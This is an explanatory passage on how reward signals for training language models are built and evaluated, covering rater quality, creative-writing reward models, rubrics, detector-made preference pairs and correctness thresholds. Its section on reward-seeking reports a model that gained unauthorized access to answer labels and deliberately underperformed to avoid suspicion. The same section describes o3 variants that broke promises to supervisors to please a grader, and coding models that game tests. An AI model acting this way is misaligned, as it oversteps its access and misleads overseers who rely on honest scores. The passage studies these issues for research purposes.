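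The three groups of labels covered different pairs of answers, and reward models trained on those pairs beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The difference in pairs could therefore explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. This is good evidence that raters who can check answers produce a better training signal than raters who only read them.

The improved data also raised accuracy on both measures that Frick and colleagues had compared. The new Skywork model reached 77.3% on human preferences and 83.4% on correctness, up from 62.2% and 62.5% for the previous model of the same size. A developer with well-informed raters may not have to give up much accuracy on one measure to improve the other.

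Help from an AI critic might work in the same way, but there is less direct evidence for it. OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find errors, but its researchers never trained an assistant on the resulting ratings to see whether the assistant improved. A critic can also mislead raters, as wrong AI verdicts misled the fact-checkers that Jain and colleagues studied.

### Preference where no answer key exists

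If two poems are both grammatical and on topic, the judgement of careful readers is the best available evidence of which is better, because a rater cannot look up the answer. A developer who rewarded only factual accuracy would not be training the model to write the better poem.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests how well reward models predict such judgements. The researchers generated stories, poems, advertisements and other creative texts, and removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or obvious departures from the request. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning original enough to publish. The final set has 1,800 English and Chinese pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

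Four standard reward models chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely more than chance. The researchers conclude that RLHF mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors rather than recognize good writing.

That seems to contradict *RM-Bench*, where reward models' scores reflected style but not errors. Both results make sense if the older reward models relied on superficial signs of quality, such as length and tidy layout, which are weak evidence of factual accuracy or literary merit.

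The average of 52.7% is also less reliable than it seems. Two of the four models have the same English average and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. One of those two was also built to judge mathematics. The best of the four chose the better English text 62.6% of the time, clearly above chance over 1,200 pairs.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did much better, reaching 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two similar models scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its success. But the result shows that a reward model can learn a lot about what trained readers like, even without information about errors.

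The choice of raters matters more here than for a mathematics problem, because there is no answer key to check their ratings against. If a developer trains on the votes of hurried readers, the model will learn to write what those readers like.

### Checked answers and rubrics

When a program can check an answer, the developer can reward correctness directly. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Raters' preferences don't affect this reward, so a well-written wrong answer still gets 0.

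Training on such a check can worsen whatever it doesn't measure. When Wen and colleagues trained a model only on whether it chose the right answer about a story, it became more accurate but argued less convincingly. A model can also earn the reward by luck. On a question with four options, a guess followed by nonsense is right a quarter of the time. Frick and colleagues left most questions that were nearly always answered wrongly out of their benchmark because the few right answers might have been lucky guesses. In training, a developer could reduce the problem by asking for an answer that is hard to guess, such as a number instead of a letter.

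Expert rubrics, like those in HealthBench, extend checking to tasks that have no single right answer. In training, an answer's total rubric score becomes its reward.

How a rubric divides its points matters more when it is used as a training reward than in a one-off test. In the rubric for crushing chest pain, 15 of the 25 points had nothing to do with calling an ambulance. A model in training will probably first learn whatever raises its score most easily. If it already tends to write long, friendly explanations, it can collect most of those 15 points well before it reliably mentions the ambulance. Giving no reward unless the response says to call an ambulance would prevent this.

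Rubrics and learned preferences seem to have different strengths. In Liu and colleagues' tests for Skywork-Reward-V2, the best rubric-based judge chose the most factual answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 84.6% for their main 8B reward model. On following precise instructions, such as a word limit, their model scored 66.2% and the rubric-based judge scored 54.4%. The rubric-based judge was nine times as large. These figures measure how well the two judge answers, and assistants trained with them might not show the same differences.

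### A detector that builds the training pairs

An automatic checker can supply training data for tasks where people would need a long time to find the errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* describes such a method for turning hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients:

1. The model writes a summary of the notes.
2. A detector marks statements that the notes don't support.
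3. The model rewrites those parts, and the detector checks the new version. They repeat this until the detector finds nothing more or they reach a fixed limit.
4. The revised summary and the original become a training pair, with the revised one as the better answer.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs, so that it makes fewer errors in its first draft.

Clinicians who didn't know which model had written a summary then counted the errors and scored the quality. The first four rows concern the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

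| Version | Unsupported statements | Contradictions and false facts | Total errors | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.79 |
| Trained on clinicians' own summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.75 |
| Revised with the detector at each use | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.27 |
| Trained on the detector's pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | – | – | 36 | 4.27 |

Training on the detector's pairs cut the errors by almost half and raised the average quality. Since clinicians counted the errors, the model can't have achieved this just by fooling the detector. The results are for the better of two detectors in each case, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

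All of the reduction came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at 8. The detector used for these pairs matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the notes, so it can easily detect a medicine that the notes never mention. It may be less able to detect when a summary reverses the instructions for the right medicine. The counts are small, but a developer who looked only at the total would miss the possibility that the training had no effect on contradictions.

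Training on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of errors. The clinicians probably knew things about their patients that weren't in the notes, and the model learned to add similar details even when nothing in the notes supported them. Good human writing is therefore not always a good training example for a model that has less information than the writer.

The effect on usefulness is less clear. Clinicians scored consistency with the notes, coherence, fluency and relevance, but they didn't count omissions or judge whether the summary would help a patient. A model could reduce its errors by leaving out an instruction the patient needs. The relevance score rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which suggests the trained model hadn't simply become less informative.

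GPT-5's result shows why the choice of signal matters. It tied for the highest average quality among the versions in the table, although it made more than twice as many errors as the trained model. The clinicians noticed the errors, since they gave GPT-5 a lower score for consistency than the original Llama model (3.55 to 4.08). But they gave it 4.73 for both coherence and fluency, so good writing made up for false statements in the average.

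### When models learn what the grader rewards

Developers cannot safely optimize an error signal without limit, because training raises the measured score, and a model can sometimes raise that score without making fewer errors. For example, a critic rewarded for each problem it reports can invent problems, and a coding model can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results.

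*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues studied whether training can make a model do what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. This is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model following either one behaves the same way. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader's rewards conflicted with the developer's wishes.

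Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

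| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents involved a conflict between users and developers, with no grader, the choices changed comparatively little over the run.

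The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that the models people use have, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks promises. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise less often than it had before it was given any, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78.

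vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result by applying the method to Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on checkable tasks. The replication was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so it doesn't refute the original finding. It does suggest that training on checkable tasks needn't always have this effect.

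Training can make a habit more common even if nobody rewards the habit itself, because the habit happens to be more common in successful answers. Suppose a model gets half of its mathematics problems right, and it speculates about the grader in 30% of its right solutions and 20% of its wrong ones, or 25% overall. If training doubles the ratio of right solutions to wrong ones, two-thirds of its solutions will be right, and the habit will appear in (2 × 30% + 20%) / 3, or about 27%, of all solutions.

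*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If training changes only how often the model gives each answer, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and weight / average weight,

where an answer's weight is the factor by which training multiplies its frequency. In the example, right solutions have twice the weight of wrong ones. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics and tracked features of its internal activity. Whether a feature had accompanied right or wrong answers at the start was associated with whether it grew or shrank, though the size of the change differed between features.

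Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, offers a broader mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader checks can raise the score on every task, whereas a trick for factoring equations helps only on problems with equations. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

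Developers often add more kinds of tasks so that a model can't rely on a trick that works on only a few. If this theory is right, that should still help against narrow tricks, but it may favour the general strategy of guessing what the grader wants.

None of this makes preference a safer signal, because a model can learn to game a reward model trained on people's choices just as it can learn to game a set of tests. This is a reason to keep some of the evaluation out of training altogether, for example by holding back some tests and having experts read a sample of the model's work.

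### Correctness as a threshold

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not leave accuracy to preference at all. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to those that fit what they already believe. A model trained on these ratings will therefore learn their misconceptions. Kazeev and Phan want factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness to be limits that no amount of approval can override. Within those limits, people's preferences can decide matters such as tone, language and reasonable trade-offs between values.

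They would apply the same limits to a model that developers reward for good outcomes. Exaggerating how well a treatment works might persuade more patients to take it, so a model rewarded only for patients' health could learn to exaggerate. If honesty were just one part of the total score, a large enough health benefit could outweigh the penalty for lying.

There is some public support for putting accuracy first. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. The answers averaged only 40 words, so many people who didn't mention truthfulness probably want it too. But respondents disagreed about what truthfulness means. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. People may therefore agree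 that accuracy should come first and still disagree about whether a particular answer is accurate.

A developer can put the idea into practice by checking answers first and consulting preferences second:

```
for each question:
    get several answers from the model
    passed = answers that address the question
             and contain no serious error
    failed = all the other answers

    if passed is empty:
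        send the question to an expert
        go to the next question

    for each answer P in passed and each answer F in failed:
        add a training pair: P is better than F

    for each two answers in passed:
        add a training pair: the one raters prefer is better
```

Suppose someone asks whether they can return a book while the Mill Road library is closed. According to the council's notice, the library closes on 3 March for about six weeks, and a van will lend books but can't take any back. The model writes four answers, and a reward model scores how much people would like each one:

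| Answer | Preference score | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Good news! Just drop it off at the van outside the town hall." | 2.1 | Fails: the van takes no returns |
| B: "No." | 0.3 | Passes |
| C: "No, the van only lends books. You can return yours when the library reopens, probably in mid-April." | 1.4 | Passes |
| D: "I'm not sure. Please ask the library." | −0.5 | Fails: it doesn't answer the question |

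Preference ratings alone would favor A, which would send the reader to the van for nothing. Checking only for false statements wouldn't distinguish between B, C and D. With the threshold, the program adds five training pairs: B and C each beat A and D, and C beats B. It adds no pair for A and D, because the developer doesn't need a model that is better at choosing between two failures.

Adding the two signals would give a different result. Suppose the developer gives each correct answer 1 point and adds the preference score. C then gets 2.4, A 2.1, B 1.3 and D −0.5. C still scores highest, but training would also favor A, which is wrong, over B, which is right. If the developer multiplied the preference score by 1.5, A would also beat C.

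The check has to penalize unnecessary refusals as well as false statements, or the model could pass by refusing every question. D would be the right answer if the notice said nothing about returns, so whoever writes the check must decide which questions the model should be able to answer. They must also decide which errors are serious, or the threshold will reject a clear medical leaflet because of one wrong year.

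The larger difficulty is finding a good enough check. Kazeev and Phan suggest measuring accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests, which check whether the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. These measures can show whether a model is reliable over many questions, but a training program can't use them to determine whether a particular answer is true.

Even a fairly good error check can fail when people prefer the wrong answers it misses. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, half of them wrong, and the check passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. People then choose their favourite from the answers that pass. If they liked right and wrong answers equally, they would choose a wrong one about 9% of the time. But if they always preferred wrong answers, they would choose one whenever at least one of the eight passed, and the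 chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 64 answers, half of them wrong, it is 97%.

Writing more answers therefore makes the result worse in this case, although the check is as good as before. Having experts examine the winning answers is more informative than testing the check on a random sample, because the model learns to imitate the winners. On a random sample, the check would catch 90% of the wrong answers, and a developer might be satisfied with that.
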